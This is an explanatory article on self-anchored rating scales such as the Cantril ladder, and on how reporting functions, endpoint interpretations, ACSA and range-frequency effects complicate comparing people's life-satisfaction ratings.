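# Self-anchored rating scales and anchoring vignettes: can people be compared by their own best and worst?

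## What a self-anchored scale is and what comparing two people on it assumes

A self-anchored scale is a rating scale on which each respondent decides what the two ends mean. The researcher supplies the numbers and a phrase such as "the best possible life for you," and each person decides what life that is. The best-known example is the Cantril ladder, which has eleven steps, from the worst possible life (0) to the best possible life (10). More than two million people have answered it, and the most widely reported ranking of countries by happiness is based on their answers.

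Anyone who ranks people by their ratings, or reports that the old are more satisfied than the young, or that a job program raised life satisfaction more than a cash grant did, assumes that one person's 7 means about the same as another's, although nobody told either of them what a 7 meant. Economists and psychologists have argued for half a century over how far that assumption holds.

### From Cantril's interview to Gallup's question

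The social psychologist Hadley Cantril and his colleague F. P. Kilpatrick set out the method in a 1960 article subtitled "A Measure of Individuals' Unique Reality Worlds." According to the entry *Kilpatrick & Cantril (1960)* in the World Database of Happiness, they interviewed a hand-picked, non-random sample of 100 American adults face to face, and the average answer was 6.56. The subtitle suggests what they wanted to measure, as does the summary line of Cantril's 1963 Scientific American article, *A Study of Aspirations*, which describes a way to find "where each man thinks he stands in his own world." Cantril soon took the further step of comparing one person's world with another's.

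Hadley Cantril's *The Pattern of Human Concerns* (1965) covers surveys in 14 countries. Easterlin's *Income and Happiness* (2001) lists the samples, which range from 480 people in West Germany to 2,366 in India and total about 16,300. The questions had to be translated from English into 26 languages. Often one translator put them into a language such as Arabic and a second translated them back into English, so that the team could look for lost nuances.

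The interview ran in a fixed order, and *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974) reprints the script. The interviewer first asked about hopes, inviting the person to describe what their life would look like "if you imagine your future in the best possible light" and to take their time. If the answer was thin, the interviewer could ask what was missing for them to be happy, and in every case had to ask "Anything else?" before going on. The interviewer then asked about fears in the same way, with the future in the worst possible light. After that, the interviewer brought out a picture of a ladder, pointed to the top as "the best possible life for you" and to the bottom as the worst, and ran a finger rapidly up and down it while asking where the person stood at present. Respondents also placed themselves in the past and in the future, and then rated their country in the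 same way.

So people described both ends of the ladder aloud just before they gave a rating, and Cantril had a record of their descriptions. But the ladder question did not mention the hopes and fears they had listed, so only the order of the questions connected the descriptions to the rating.

Cantril sorted the hopes into categories. In the United States, 65% of respondents mentioned economic matters, 48% health and 47% family. Across all the countries, about three-quarters named material circumstances and about half named family, while fewer than one in twenty mentioned war, civil liberty or social equality.

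The modern question is much shorter. Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder numbered from zero to 10, where the top represents "the best possible life for you" and the bottom the worst, and to say on which step "you personally feel you stand at this time." A second question asks which step they expect to stand on in about five years. Gallup's version omits the conversation about hopes and fears, so there is no record of what each respondent took the ends to mean. People now define the ends silently, in a few seconds, if they define them at all. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* points out that the ladder spread around the world with little research on how respondents interpret it, and the paper's title states one finding on that question.

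Gallup has included the ladder in its World Poll since 2005, and in a typical year it interviews more than 100,000 people in about 140 countries. The annual World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer over three years. The newest averages in Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026) cover 2023 to 2025, and FOX 29's *World's happiest countries 2026 revealed; here's where US ranks* (2026) reported that Finland ranked first again. Other researchers use the ladder within a single country. A Korean national panel, for example, has included it since 2017.

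The ladder's wording and number of steps vary between versions. A study of Vietnamese children, *High doses of a national preschool program*, used steps numbered 1 to 9. A modified version in the World Database of Happiness drops "for you" from the descriptions of both ends, so a respondent could reasonably think of the best life anyone might have. The Vietnamese study also cautions that the ladder is more useful for differences within a country, and for changes within a person, than for comparing levels between countries, as the country rankings do.

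Besides ranking averages, Gallup classes people as "thriving" if they put themselves at 7 or above now and expect to be at 8 or above in five years, "suffering" if both answers are 4 or below, and "struggling" otherwise. By this count fewer than 1% of Danes were suffering, against 40% of Zimbabweans. Gallup chose the cut-offs because the groups differ in other ways, with the thriving reporting fewer health problems, less worry and fewer sick days. These differences are good evidence that the answers track something real, but weaker evidence that a Dane's 4 and a Zimbabwean's 4 are the same, as a single cut-off for every country assumes. Differences in how people use numbers probably don't explain all of a gap as wide as the one between Denmark and Zimbabwe, but they might explain all of a gap of half a step.

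### One state, two answers

The *latent state* is what a rating is meant to measure, such as how well a person's life is going. No one can observe it directly. The *reporting function* is the rule by which a person turns that state into a number. In *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, Goff (2022) writes this as R = r(H), where H is the person's happiness, R is their answer, and r is a function that may differ between people. He assumes little about r except that becoming happier never leads a person to give a lower answer.

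*Differential item functioning*, or DIF, occurs when reporting functions differ. People in the same latent state then give different answers because they read or use the scale differently. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that a Yemeni would call moderate and a Kuwaiti would call destitute.

Suppose there were a master scale from 0 to 100 for how well a life is going, although none exists, which is why comparing people's answers is difficult. Ruth and Omar both stand at 60. The worst and best lives Ruth can imagine for herself are at 0 and 100, so she is six-tenths of the way up and answers 6 on the ladder. The worst and best lives Omar can imagine for himself are at 20 and 70, so he is 40 points up a 50-point range and answers 8.

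Both answered accurately and honestly, and they are equally well off, but their answers are two steps apart. If Omar's life then gets a little worse, falling to 55, he answers 7. That is still above Ruth's answer, so a reader of the survey would conclude that he is doing better than she is when he is doing worse.

Goff's paper shows how much a researcher can learn without solving this problem. Take people who bought lottery tickets, some of whom won. Chance decided who won, so people like Ruth and people like Omar turn up among winners and losers in about equal proportion. A difference in average answers therefore shows whether winning made people happier, provided the effect runs in the same direction for everyone and winning doesn't change how people use the scale. But this measures only the effect of an event. Goff says explicitly that his results do not allow anyone to rank groups by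 their average happiness, as a league table of countries does. To do that, researchers must either make an assumption about reporting functions or measure them. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed the best-known way of measuring them, in which respondents also rate short descriptions of fictional people. The spread in those ratings shows how differently respondents use the scale.

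### Range normalization

What Ruth and Omar did in their heads has a formula. Let v(x) be the value a person puts on an outcome x, in whatever units one has. Range normalization rescales those values so that the person's worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1:

u(x) = (v(x) − v(worst)) / (v(best) − v(worst))

For Ruth, u = (60 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.6. For Omar, u = (60 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.8. Multiplying by ten gives their ladder answers, 6 and 8. On a self-anchored scale, each respondent in effect does their own range normalization, assuming they use the steps evenly.

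Proposals for AI systems that weigh many people's interests use the formula because these systems need a common scale before they can add up different people's preferences. A person's choices show how strong their preferences are relative to each other, but not relative to someone else's. Setting everyone's worst to 0 and best to 1 provides a common scale, and nobody gains influence by multiplying all their numbers by ten.

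The formula keeps a person's position within their range but discards the range's width. Ruth's range spans 100 points of the master scale and Omar's spans 50. One step on the ladder therefore equals 10 points for her and 5 for him, and a reader can't tell this from their answers.

### Three assumptions

A researcher who treats ladder answers like temperatures must assume that the endpoints mean the same to different people, that the steps between them are evenly spaced, and that both the endpoints' meaning and the spacing stay fixed over time. Any of these assumptions can hold while the others fail. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, similarly distinguish whether answers are comparable across people or years from how the steps are spaced.

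**The endpoints mean the same to different people.** This assumption requires the lives at the endpoints to be equally good or bad, but their contents can differ. If Ruth dreams of a farm and Omar of a concert career, the tops of their ladders are level as long as the farm would be as good for Ruth as the concert career would be for Omar.

The best-known defense of comparing people on self-anchored scales is Easterlin's. He argued in 1974, and again in 2001, that people everywhere mention much the same hopes, chiefly a living, a family and good health, because most people everywhere spend their days in much the same way. He thought this lent credence to comparing large groups, such as social classes, but he did not think it let anyone compare two individuals directly.

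This has some merit. If endpoints vary from person to person without any pattern, much of the variation will cancel out in an average over thousands of people. But people who name the same concerns can still have different standards for them. A decent standard of living can head the list in both Nigeria and West Germany and mean quite different things in each, and Easterlin himself noted that the specific concerns often differ. The way people use a scale can also follow a pattern. Goff cites work by Barrington-Leigh, who found that people with less formal education more often pick the ends or the midpoint of a life-satisfaction scale. If scale use varies with education or nationality, averaging will not remove that variation from comparisons between educational or national groups.

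**The steps are evenly spaced.** Ranking two people does not require this. If Ruth and Omar had the same reporting function, even an uneven one, the one with the higher answer would be happier. Comparing averages does require it. Suppose everyone in one town answers 5, while in another town half the people answer 2 and half answer 9, for an average of 5.5. The second town looks happier. But if the top steps lie close together, so that a 9 is only as high as a 7 would be on an even ladder, the second town's average is 4.5 and the order flips, although no one's endpoints or answers have changed.

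Researchers often assume that the steps on a scale are evenly spaced. The Korean study *Predictors of subjective well-being in Korean men and women* treats the ladder as a "theoretically equal interval" measure. In experiments with rating scales, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people depart from even spacing only mildly, but that even mild departures can change the relative size of effects, such as how much income would make up for losing a job.

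**Both stay fixed over time.** This assumption matters when a researcher asks the same people again, or compares this year's average with one from 1975. Omar, at 60, answered 8. He then gets a better job and moves up to 65. He also meets people who live very well, and the best life he can picture for himself rises from 70 to 95. He has now covered 45 of the 75 points between his worst and best, so he answers 6. His answer has dropped by two steps even though his life has improved.

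Easterlin argued that average happiness seemed not to rise with national income because growth also raises people's aspirations, which cancels its benefit. This could mean that people who want more are no happier than before, in which case the flat line is accurate. It could also mean that they are happier but the top of the ladder has moved up, as Omar's did. The ladder answers would be the same in both cases.

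### Do the ranges match, and should they count equally?

Whether people mean the same thing by their endpoints is a hard factual question. Answering it would not settle the moral question of whether each person's range should count equally.

Suppose researchers established that Ruth's range is twice as wide as Omar's. Range normalization would still give the two ranges equal weight, so an improvement of the same size would count twice as much for Omar as for Ruth. A defender could say that votes work this way too, since everyone gets one however much they care. A critic could answer that Ruth has more at stake. Measuring their ranges better would show how much difference the dispute makes, but not who is right.

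If everyone's range turned out to be equally wide, though, normalizing would leave people's relative weights unchanged, and there would be nothing to argue about. The more the ranges differ in width, the more a rule of equal ranges redistributes weight among people.

Researchers can also survey people's moral views, which is different from studying how they use a scale. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) asked respondents how important it was to raise life satisfaction by one unit for people at different points of a 0 to 10 scale, from 2 upwards. How strongly respondents disliked inequality in well-being varied with their personal characteristics. The question assumes that a unit is the same size for everyone, so it asks for a moral judgment without testing whether people's ratings are comparable.

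The two questions are easy to confuse, and Easterlin came close to confusing them in his early defense of the ladder. He pointed out that pollsters add up voters' opinions of presidential candidates even though voters judge by different criteria, and he argued that happiness could be treated the same way. The comparison is fair as a way of counting people, because a poll counts each voter once without assuming that one voter's approval is as strong as another's. Ranking how well people live by their average ladder scores does require an assumption of that kind.

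## Wording the endpoints: what people picture as the best and worst possible life

Survey designers choose the wording of the endpoints, but each respondent decides what it means. People can interpret "the best possible life for you" in different ways. One person may think of the best life any human could have, another of the best life still within their own reach, and a third of the happiest years they have already had. The *endpoint scope* is the set of lives a person has in mind when reading an endpoint.

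Scope can move an answer by several steps. Take Mina, who stands at 60 on the imaginary master scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that the worst and best lives any human could have are at 0 and 100, that the worst and best she could have herself are at 20 and 80, and that the worst and best periods she has lived through are at 35 and 70. Her answer on a ladder from 0 to 10 depends on what she has in mind at each end:

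| What 0 means to her | What 10 means to her | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worst life of any human (0) | Best life of any human (100) | 6 |
| Worst she could have (20) | Best she could have (80) | 7 |
| Worst she has lived through (35) | Best she has lived through (70) | 7 |
| Worst she has lived through (35) | Best life of any human (100) | 4 |
| Worst life of any human (0) | Best she has lived through (70) | 9 |

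Mina's life is the same in every row. When she uses the same scope at both ends, a wider scope moves her answer toward the middle, but only by a step. Mixing scopes changes her answer much more. She looks unhappy if she compares her life with the best anyone could have and the worst she has known, and almost perfectly happy if she compares it with the best she has known and the worst anyone could have.

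### Possible lives and expected lives

The words "for you" in Gallup's ladder point people toward lives they could have. A version in the World Database of Happiness narrows the endpoints further. The bottom is "the worst life you might reasonably expect to have" and the top is "the best life you might expect to have." Because "reasonably" appears only at the bottom, a careful reader might exclude freak disasters from the worst life but include a lottery win in the best. This version has nine steps and asks where the person's life was for most of the past year instead of where it stands now.

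Expected lives are probably easier to picture than possible ones, but expectations depend on a person's prospects. Imagine two women who both stand at 40 on the master scale and expect never to fall below 20. One has little schooling and no savings, and expects never to rise above 50. The other is about to qualify as a doctor and expects to reach 80. On a scale from 0 for the worst life each expects to 10 for the best, the first has covered 20 of 30 points and answers 7, while the second has covered 20 of 60 and answers 3. The woman with worse prospects reports the better life, though the two are equally well off today. Their answers are useful for learning how people feel they are doing against their own expectations, but misleading for working out who needs help.

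Asking about the best "possible" life doesn't remove the problem, because what people can imagine also depends on what they have seen. The word also leaves open whether to go by what a person wants now or what they want at other ages. *What we talk about when we talk about life satisfaction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its author wanting very different things at five and in their twenties, and expecting to want different things again in middle age. Perhaps the top should be the most satisfying life a person can imagine now, given what they know about themselves. But then someone already at 10 may find an improvement they had never imagined. The scale has no room above 10, so either they were not at 10 before or the meaning of 10 has changed.

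### The best and worst periods of one's own past

A researcher can avoid much of this vagueness by anchoring the scale in things that have already happened. Jan Bernheim, a doctor who treated people with advanced cancer, did this in the early 1980s with Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment, or ACSA ("anamnestic" means drawn from memory). Cancer treatment often trades length of life against quality of life, so Bernheim wanted to know how his patients really felt, and asking "How are you?" didn't tell him. Møller recounts a joke that Bernheim liked to use to explain why, in which a man says he is good, then answers "Not good" when his friend asks him to say a little more, in two words.

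*Subjective wellbeing and psychological symptoms of university students during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a telephone survey that used ACSA, describes the procedure. Respondents first identify the best and worst periods of their lives, which become +5 and −5 on the scale. They then rate how they have been recently, typically over the last two weeks, relative to those two periods. They use the same two periods at later interviews.

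ACSA is useful for patients because it repeats the anchors. Doctors had noticed that answers to ordinary questions about well-being barely changed when a patient's condition did, probably because healthy people compare themselves with healthy people, and sick people with other sick people. Suppose a woman is at 65 on the master scale before she falls ill, and compares herself with healthy people whose lives run from 40 to 90. She is halfway up, so she answers 5. Illness takes her down to 45, and now she compares herself with other patients, whose lives run from 20 to 70. She is halfway up again and still answers 5, although she has lost 20 points. If she uses ACSA instead, and the worst and best periods of her life were at 30 and 80, she answers +2 before the illness and −2 during it.

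Bernheim's method, Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA), uses the same arithmetic as range normalization, but the range runs from the worst to the best period of the person's own life. One person's ratings can then be compared over time, as long as they remember those two periods the same way each time. The social scientist Mark Fabian, commenting on a 2006 paper by Bernheim and colleagues, found its example of transplant surgery instructive and thought ACSA could be better than the usual questions for judging an intervention's effects.

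But he objected to using it more widely, because he thought people should be able to imagine possibilities as well as look back on what they have experienced. He was thinking particularly of the young and people in developing countries. Suppose a woman who has always been very poor has had a quality of life between 15 and 25 on some common scale, and is now at 23. She answers +3. A man whose quality of life has ranged from 60 to 90 and is now 66 answers −3. ACSA puts her six steps above him. Both have answered correctly, but anyone who used their answers to decide where to send aid would send it to the man.

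ACSA also has trouble when someone's present is worse than anything before it. If the patient falls to 25, below her old worst period, the scale has no number for her. She can stay at −5, which hides how much worse things have become, or make the illness her new worst period, which puts her earlier and later answers on different scales. This could happen often among people with a serious disease. ACSA therefore suits studies that follow people over a few months or years better than it suits comparisons between people, and it needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when someone passes one of their own endpoints.

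### What the ladder brings to mind

Besides the wording of the ends, respondents see or have to picture a ladder, and they read the words "top" and "bottom." For *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (2024), the psychologist August Nilsson and four colleagues showed 1,581 UK adults, recruited through the online platform Prolific, one of five versions of the question. One group saw the original ladder. A second saw the question without the ladder, and a third saw it without the ladder or the words "bottom" and "top." The last two groups also had no ladder, and their scales ran up to the happiest or the most harmonious life. Each group had between 289 and 361 people. After rating their own lives, participants described what the ends of the scale meant to them, about three words at a time, and chose the level they would prefer to be at.

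The researchers then counted how many of the words people used for the top belonged to two ready-made dictionaries, one of words about power and one of words about money. The share was 17.3% with the ladder, about 11% without it, 7% when "bottom" and "top" were also removed, and about 5% when the question asked about the most harmonious life. These are shares of words, so they don't measure how many people thought about wealth. Someone who wrote "rich, wealthy, powerful" counts three times. The power dictionary also includes "own," so a modest wish for one's own home raises the power count. But this applies to every version of the question, so it can't easily explain why the share more than halved.

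The ladder and the words "bottom" and "top" seem to increase thoughts of rank more than thoughts of money. In the ladder group, words about power and money were about equally common, at roughly 9% each. In the group whose question left out the ladder, "bottom" and "top", money words were at about 5% and power words at about 2%. This group wrote about financial security and comfort more than about being rich, and mentioned health and family more than the ladder group did.

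The size of these differences depends on which versions one compares. Nilsson and colleagues trained a statistical model to tell from a person's descriptions which version they had seen. Given one description from the ladder group and one from the group without a ladder, the model correctly identified which was which 62% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. When the comparison was between the ladder and the most harmonious life, it was correct 85% of the time. Removing the ladder therefore changes what people think of somewhat, while replacing "best" with "most harmonious" changes it a great deal, though the scale may then be measuring something else.

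A weakness of the design is that Nilsson and colleagues assigned people at random only within each of two rounds. They ran the ladder and no-ladder versions in February 2022 and the other three versions a month later, when they paid participants less. The comparison of the ladder with the no-ladder version is therefore cleaner than the other comparisons, although the groups were similar in age, sex and social status, and a month is unlikely to have halved people's interest in power and money.

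Participants' ratings of their own lives also tracked their sense of social status more closely in the ladder group than in the others. The coefficient was 0.54, against 0.43 without the ladder and 0.31 for the happiest life. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. People also rated their status on a ladder, so some of the agreement may come from answering two similar-looking questions.

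The most puzzling result is the level people said they would prefer, which averaged 8.4 with the ladder and 8.9 without it. Fewer than a third of the ladder group wanted to be at 10, and there was no majority for the top step in the other groups either. If 10 is the best possible life for you, it's hard to see why you would rather have an 8. Some people may picture a life at the top that they don't want, such as great wealth with long hours and no friends, which would fit the lower preference under the ladder. But the top was also unpopular when it stood for the happiest life, so wealth can't be the full explanation. Others may think a 10 is unrealistic, or that it would be greedy to ask for one. Nilsson and colleagues found no clear explanation.

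Whether people would most like to be on step 10 matters for range normalization, where 1 is supposed to be a person's favorite outcome. If someone would rather be on step 8, treating step 10 as their favorite gets their preferences wrong.

### Asking people what their endpoints were

Nilsson's participants described the top of the scale without having to say whose life it was. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a pilot survey of 128 people in the UK, researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how charities can increase well-being, asked about this directly. Participants first rated their satisfaction with life from 0, "extremely dissatisfied," to 10, "extremely satisfied," and were later asked what they had meant by 10 and by 0. The options for each ran from the widest scope to the narrowest. For 10, they were the most satisfied "any human could possibly be," the most satisfied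 anyone has ever been, the most satisfied anyone they know has been, the most they thought they could become, the most they had ever been, and the most they remembered feeling in the last five years. They could also write their own answer.

Most people chose one of two interpretations of each endpoint, and the rest were spread across several others, even though they all read the same question in the same country and on the same website. For the top, 42.2% (54 people) thought of the most satisfied they themselves could become, and 34.4% (44 people) thought of the most satisfied any human could be. For the bottom, 47.7% (61 people) thought of any human and 33.6% (43 people) thought of themselves.

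Only 70% chose the same scope for both ends. Since 61 people meant any human at the bottom and 44 did at the top, at least 17 meant any human only at the bottom. Mina answered 9 because she mixed scopes in this way. Perhaps people find the worst human life easier to picture than the best because they have seen wars and famines on the news. If the pattern held in larger samples, it would raise average ratings even if people's lives were no better.

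With 128 people, each percentage could easily be off by 8 points, so the pilot can't establish which scope is more common at the top. Wider scopes should pull ratings toward the middle, but the average ratings of people who chose the two common options hardly differed. The institute's researchers point out that their sample was too small to test this. They also suspect that some people had not thought about the endpoints until the question forced them to, and so may have made up their answers after the fact. The phrase "could possibly be" is also vague, because it might cover a life that is possible today or one that only future technology would allow. The researchers left this open because they feared that a more exact question would overburden people.

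The pilot also included scales for things that can be measured. Participants rated their own height, number of friends and income from 0 to 10, gave the real figures, and then said what figures they would count as a 0 and a 10. The table gives the averages, with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers varied, in brackets.

| | Counts as 0 | Counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 138 cm (19) | 197 cm (17) |
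| Friends | 1.8 (1.6) | 25.7 (27.2) |
| Income | £12,352 (£7,431) | £176,960 (£278,397) |

For height, people largely agreed on the endpoints, which they took from those they see around them. You might notice someone 197 cm tall on a train, but that is far below the height of the tallest human who ever lived. For friends and income, they roughly agreed only about the bottom. The standard deviations at the top are larger than the averages, which happens when a few people name enormous figures. The best possible life, like income and unlike height, has no visible limit, so people's ideas of it probably vary more like their ideas of a top income than their ideas of a top height, although the pilot didn't measure that.

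More encouragingly, people's endpoints in the same data didn't seem to depend on their own position. Taller people, for example, did not put the 10 for height noticeably higher than shorter people did. If the same were true of life satisfaction, differences in endpoints would mostly cancel out in averages over large groups. The institute's researchers rightly call this tentative evidence that answers are comparable, since they judged it by looking at graphs of 128 people's answers. The result also may not carry over to life satisfaction, because people can learn little from their own height about how tall others can be, whereas the life they have led may strongly affect what better and worse lives they can imagine.

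The institute intended the pilot as a trial for a larger survey. According to SOEP's *Evaluating the comparability of life satisfaction responses*, Caspar Kaiser, one of the pilot's authors, and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve also worked on questions for a German household panel. The questions test whether different people use the life-satisfaction scale in the same way and whether each person uses it consistently over time.

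### Steps that people never use

For *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues interviewed 100 UK residents about how they had arrived at their life-satisfaction ratings. Researchers mostly use such cognitive interviews to check whether people understand a question before a large survey. The results supported earlier evidence that life-satisfaction scales measure something real, but contradicted the assumptions that researchers rely on when they compare ratings. Many people never use the top of the scale, major shocks seem to change what its points mean, and people rarely say they space its points evenly.

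People who agree on what the endpoints mean can still answer differently if some of them avoid the top of the scale. Suppose Mina's brother also stands at 60, and also takes 0 and 10 to mean the worst and best lives any human could have. But he thinks nobody should ever claim more than an 8, so he fits the whole range into the steps from 0 to 8 and answers 5 where Mina answers 6. Rewording the endpoints wouldn't reveal this, because the two already agree on what they mean. Avoiding the top may be fairly common, since some people apparently treat the top step as one that no one actually reaches. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, none of the 128 participants gave their life a 10, and fewer than a third of Nilsson's ladder group wanted to be at the top.

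Discussing the interviews in his Substack newsletter, Fabian described a woman with long COVID whose scale had shifted. He thought she could understand that her life was worse than before, and that only the meaning of her numbers had changed. If someone like her kept giving the same numbers, researchers who assume that scales stay fixed would take this as a sign that she had adapted to her illness.

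One reader of the newsletter doubted that people can report how they chose a number, and suggested that some of the explanations might be made up afterwards. Fabian replied that a couple of interviewees did seem to be doing this, but that most had sensible ways of thinking about their lives, which surprised two of his co-authors. He doesn't fully trust the explanations either. At the end of each interview, the researchers asked whether the person wanted to change their rating. He recalls that only about five did, all upward, and that those he had interviewed thought they had been too grumpy at the start. This suggests that the ratings are stable over the length of a conversation. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are true, since people may also stick to a number to avoid seeming inconsistent.

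### What to ask respondents

Researchers who want to know what people picture as the best and worst possible life should ask for the ordinary rating first, because asking about the endpoints beforehand would change what people picture. The exception is a test of that effect, in which a random half of the sample describes its endpoints before rating and the other half after. Any difference between the average ratings shows how much people leave out when they answer the ordinary question.

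A short set of follow-up questions could be:

1. When you chose your number, did you have a particular best life or worst life in mind, or neither?
2. In a few words, what would a life at 10 be like? And a life at 0?
3. Is 10 the best life that any person could have, the best you could have, the best you have had so far, or something else? (Then the same for 0, as a separate question.)
4. Which step would you most like to be on? If it isn't 10, why not?
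5. Are there any steps that you would never choose, however your life went?

Each of these questions addresses a problem in the evidence. The first lets people say they had nothing in mind, which the pilot's list of options didn't encourage them to do. Half the respondents should see the third question's options in reverse order, since people may favor whatever comes first. The reasons in the fourth would help explain why so few people want the best possible life. The fifth identifies people like Mina's brother.

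Participants in Nilsson's two rounds typically spent between three and five and a half minutes on the whole survey, including the descriptions. Descriptions can also be useful in repeated surveys of the same people. *Measuring Scale Norming in Longitudinal Life Satisfaction Reporting* (Fabian, 2021) proposed asking respondents to describe what each point on their scale means and showing them those descriptions in later waves, to track whether their lives had changed or only their scales.

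Comparing groups requires a much larger sample than the pilot's. To have a good chance of detecting that 45% of one group and 35% of another mean their own best life by a 10, a researcher needs nearly 400 people in each. The researcher can then check whether a gap in average ratings shrinks when the comparison includes only people with the same scope at both ends. If it does, differences in scope probably produced part of the gap. If it doesn't, the endpoints may still differ, because two people who both mean "the best life I could have" may picture very different lives.

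## Choosing what people rate: range and frequency effects

Two people can agree on what 0 and 10 mean and still give the same thing different numbers, because they are comparing it with different things. A salary of $46,000 looks better after a list of mostly lower salaries than after a list of mostly higher ones. On the Cantril ladder, respondents rate only their own life and supply the comparisons themselves. Researchers who ask people to rate several outcomes on one scale supply many of the comparisons, so their choice of outcomes affects every rating.

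### A compromise between position and rank

The best-known account of how this works is *range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. Psychologists had mostly followed Harry Helson, who held that people judge a thing by how far it lies from the average of everything they have in mind. If so, the item people call neutral should be the average one. Parducci and his colleagues found in 1960 that it lay between the midpoint of the range and the median, the item with as many others above it as below. He concluded that people use two rules at once and settle on a compromise. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes it as:

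J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items, (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest), which is range normalization applied to the items shown. F is the item's rank, (place from the bottom − 1) / (number of items − 1), which equals the share of the other items that lie below it. The weight w sets how much position counts relative to rank, and in many experiments it is close to 0.5. Some papers attach w to F instead. The rank part reflects a habit of using all parts of the scale about equally often, much as a teacher might give similar numbers of each grade whatever the class was like.

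Take an outcome worth 40 on some common scale, and let w be 0.5. It appears in three different sets:

| Set shown | R | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, **40**, 50, 60, 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| 0, 10, 20, **40**, 100 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.575 |
| 0, 10, 20, **40**, 200 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 |

The outcome is worth 40 in every row. The first two rows have the same lowest and highest items and differ only in the middle ones, but the outcome's rating rises from about 3 to about 6 on a ten-point scale. Raising the top item from 100 to 200 then lowers the rating by a point. An outcome worth 50 gets 0.5 in the first set, while the outcome worth 40 gets 0.575 in the second, so anyone comparing ratings across the two sets would put them in the wrong order.

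### More money, less satisfaction

Ranks run evenly from 0 to 1 however good or bad the items are, so the average F is always 0.5. Only R can change the average rating, which equals 0.5 + w × (average value − midpoint) / range. A person's average rating will be high if most of the items lie near the top of their range, even if the items are poor by other people's standards.

Parducci tested this with money. On each trial, participants turned over one of three cards, won the amount on it, and rated how satisfying that was from 1 to 7. All three cards in a trial had the same value, so the choice made no difference. In one condition the winnings ran from 1 to 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range. In the other they ran from 7 to 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups won an average of 14 cents per trial. The first group's ratings averaged 4.5 and the second's 3.4, close to the 4.5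 and 3.5 that the formula predicts with w at 0.5. None of the 30 people in the second group had an average as high as 4.5.

Parducci then calculated what would happen if the experimenter replaced half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30 cents. Everyone would win more, but 21 cents would no longer be the top of the range, and the predicted average would fall from 4.5 to 4.0. He doesn't report running this version of the experiment.

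Smith, Diener and Wedell (1989), in *Intrapersonal and Social Comparison Determinants of Happiness*, asked whether the same thing happens when people compare themselves with others. They gave 158 students at the University of Illinois sets of test scores or of tips from waiting tables at university functions. Each set was described either as the student's own results over time or as the results of a group of similar students. Some students saw mostly low results and a few high ones, while others saw the reverse. They rated how satisfied they would be with each of six results, from 1 to 11.

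Any given result got a higher rating in the mostly low set, as the formula predicts. But the average rating was higher in the mostly high set, even when the actual results had the same mean. For a student's own results, the average was 5.9 in the mostly low set and 6.4 in the mostly high set. For a group's results, the averages were 5.6 and 6.3. The researchers estimated that rank had a weight of 0.71 when people compared their own results over time and 0.47 when they compared themselves with others. They hadn't expected this difference and could only speculate about the reason. In the example above, a rank weight of 0.71 would widen the gap between the first two sets from 0.25 to about 0.36.

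The students in this study only imagined receiving a test score or a tip, and they had the rest of the set on the page in front of them, which probably makes the comparison more prominent than it is in real life. Most of Parducci's evidence comes from ratings of things like weights and the sizes of squares, where the experimenter controls almost everything the person could compare them with.

### Six theories and two lists of salaries

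Rival theories can also explain such results, and they have different implications for which items to show. If only rank counted, for example, a researcher could include one extreme outcome without doing much harm. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, designed two experiments to separate six theories, including range-frequency theory. In Helson's *adaptation-level theory*, people compare a salary with the average. In *correlation-regression theory*, they also consider how spread out the salaries are. In *ensemble theory*, they compare a salary with the average and with one extreme, which is the highest salary for above-average salaries and the lowest for below-average ones. In *decision by sampling*, they recall other salaries and count how many are lower, so only rank matters. *Inferred-distribution theory* is a variant in which they use the average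 and the extremes to imagine a bell curve, then judge where the salary would rank in it.

In the first experiment, 325 people recruited through Reddit and Twitter imagined finding a list of what 22 equally qualified colleagues earned for the same job. They rated from 1 to 7 how happy they would be with each salary. There were two lists, both running from $40,000 to $52,000 and with almost the same average, but with the salaries bunched in different places. Seven salaries appeared on both, including these five:

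| Salary | Place from the bottom, list 1 | Place from the bottom, list 2 | Happier with it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42,000 | 7th | 2nd | List 1 |
| $44,000 | 8th | 8th | About equal |
| $46,000 | 9th | 14th | List 2 |
| $48,000 | 15th | 15th | About equal |
| $50,000 | 21st | 16th | List 1 |

The advantage switches from one list to the other and back, following the ranks. A theory that uses only the average, the spread and the extremes can't produce two switches, because all three are nearly the same for both lists. That rules out four of the six theories and leaves decision by sampling and range-frequency theory.

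The second experiment changed the extremes but kept the ranks the same. The participants, nearly all of them students, each saw one of four lists of 19 salaries. The lowest salary was $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was $52,000 or $70,000. Thirteen salaries in between appeared on every list at the same ranks. If only rank mattered, those 13 would have received the same ratings on every list, but people were happiest with them when both extremes were low and least happy when both were high. Changing one extreme shifted ratings along the whole list, including those at the other end, which counts against ensemble theory as well.

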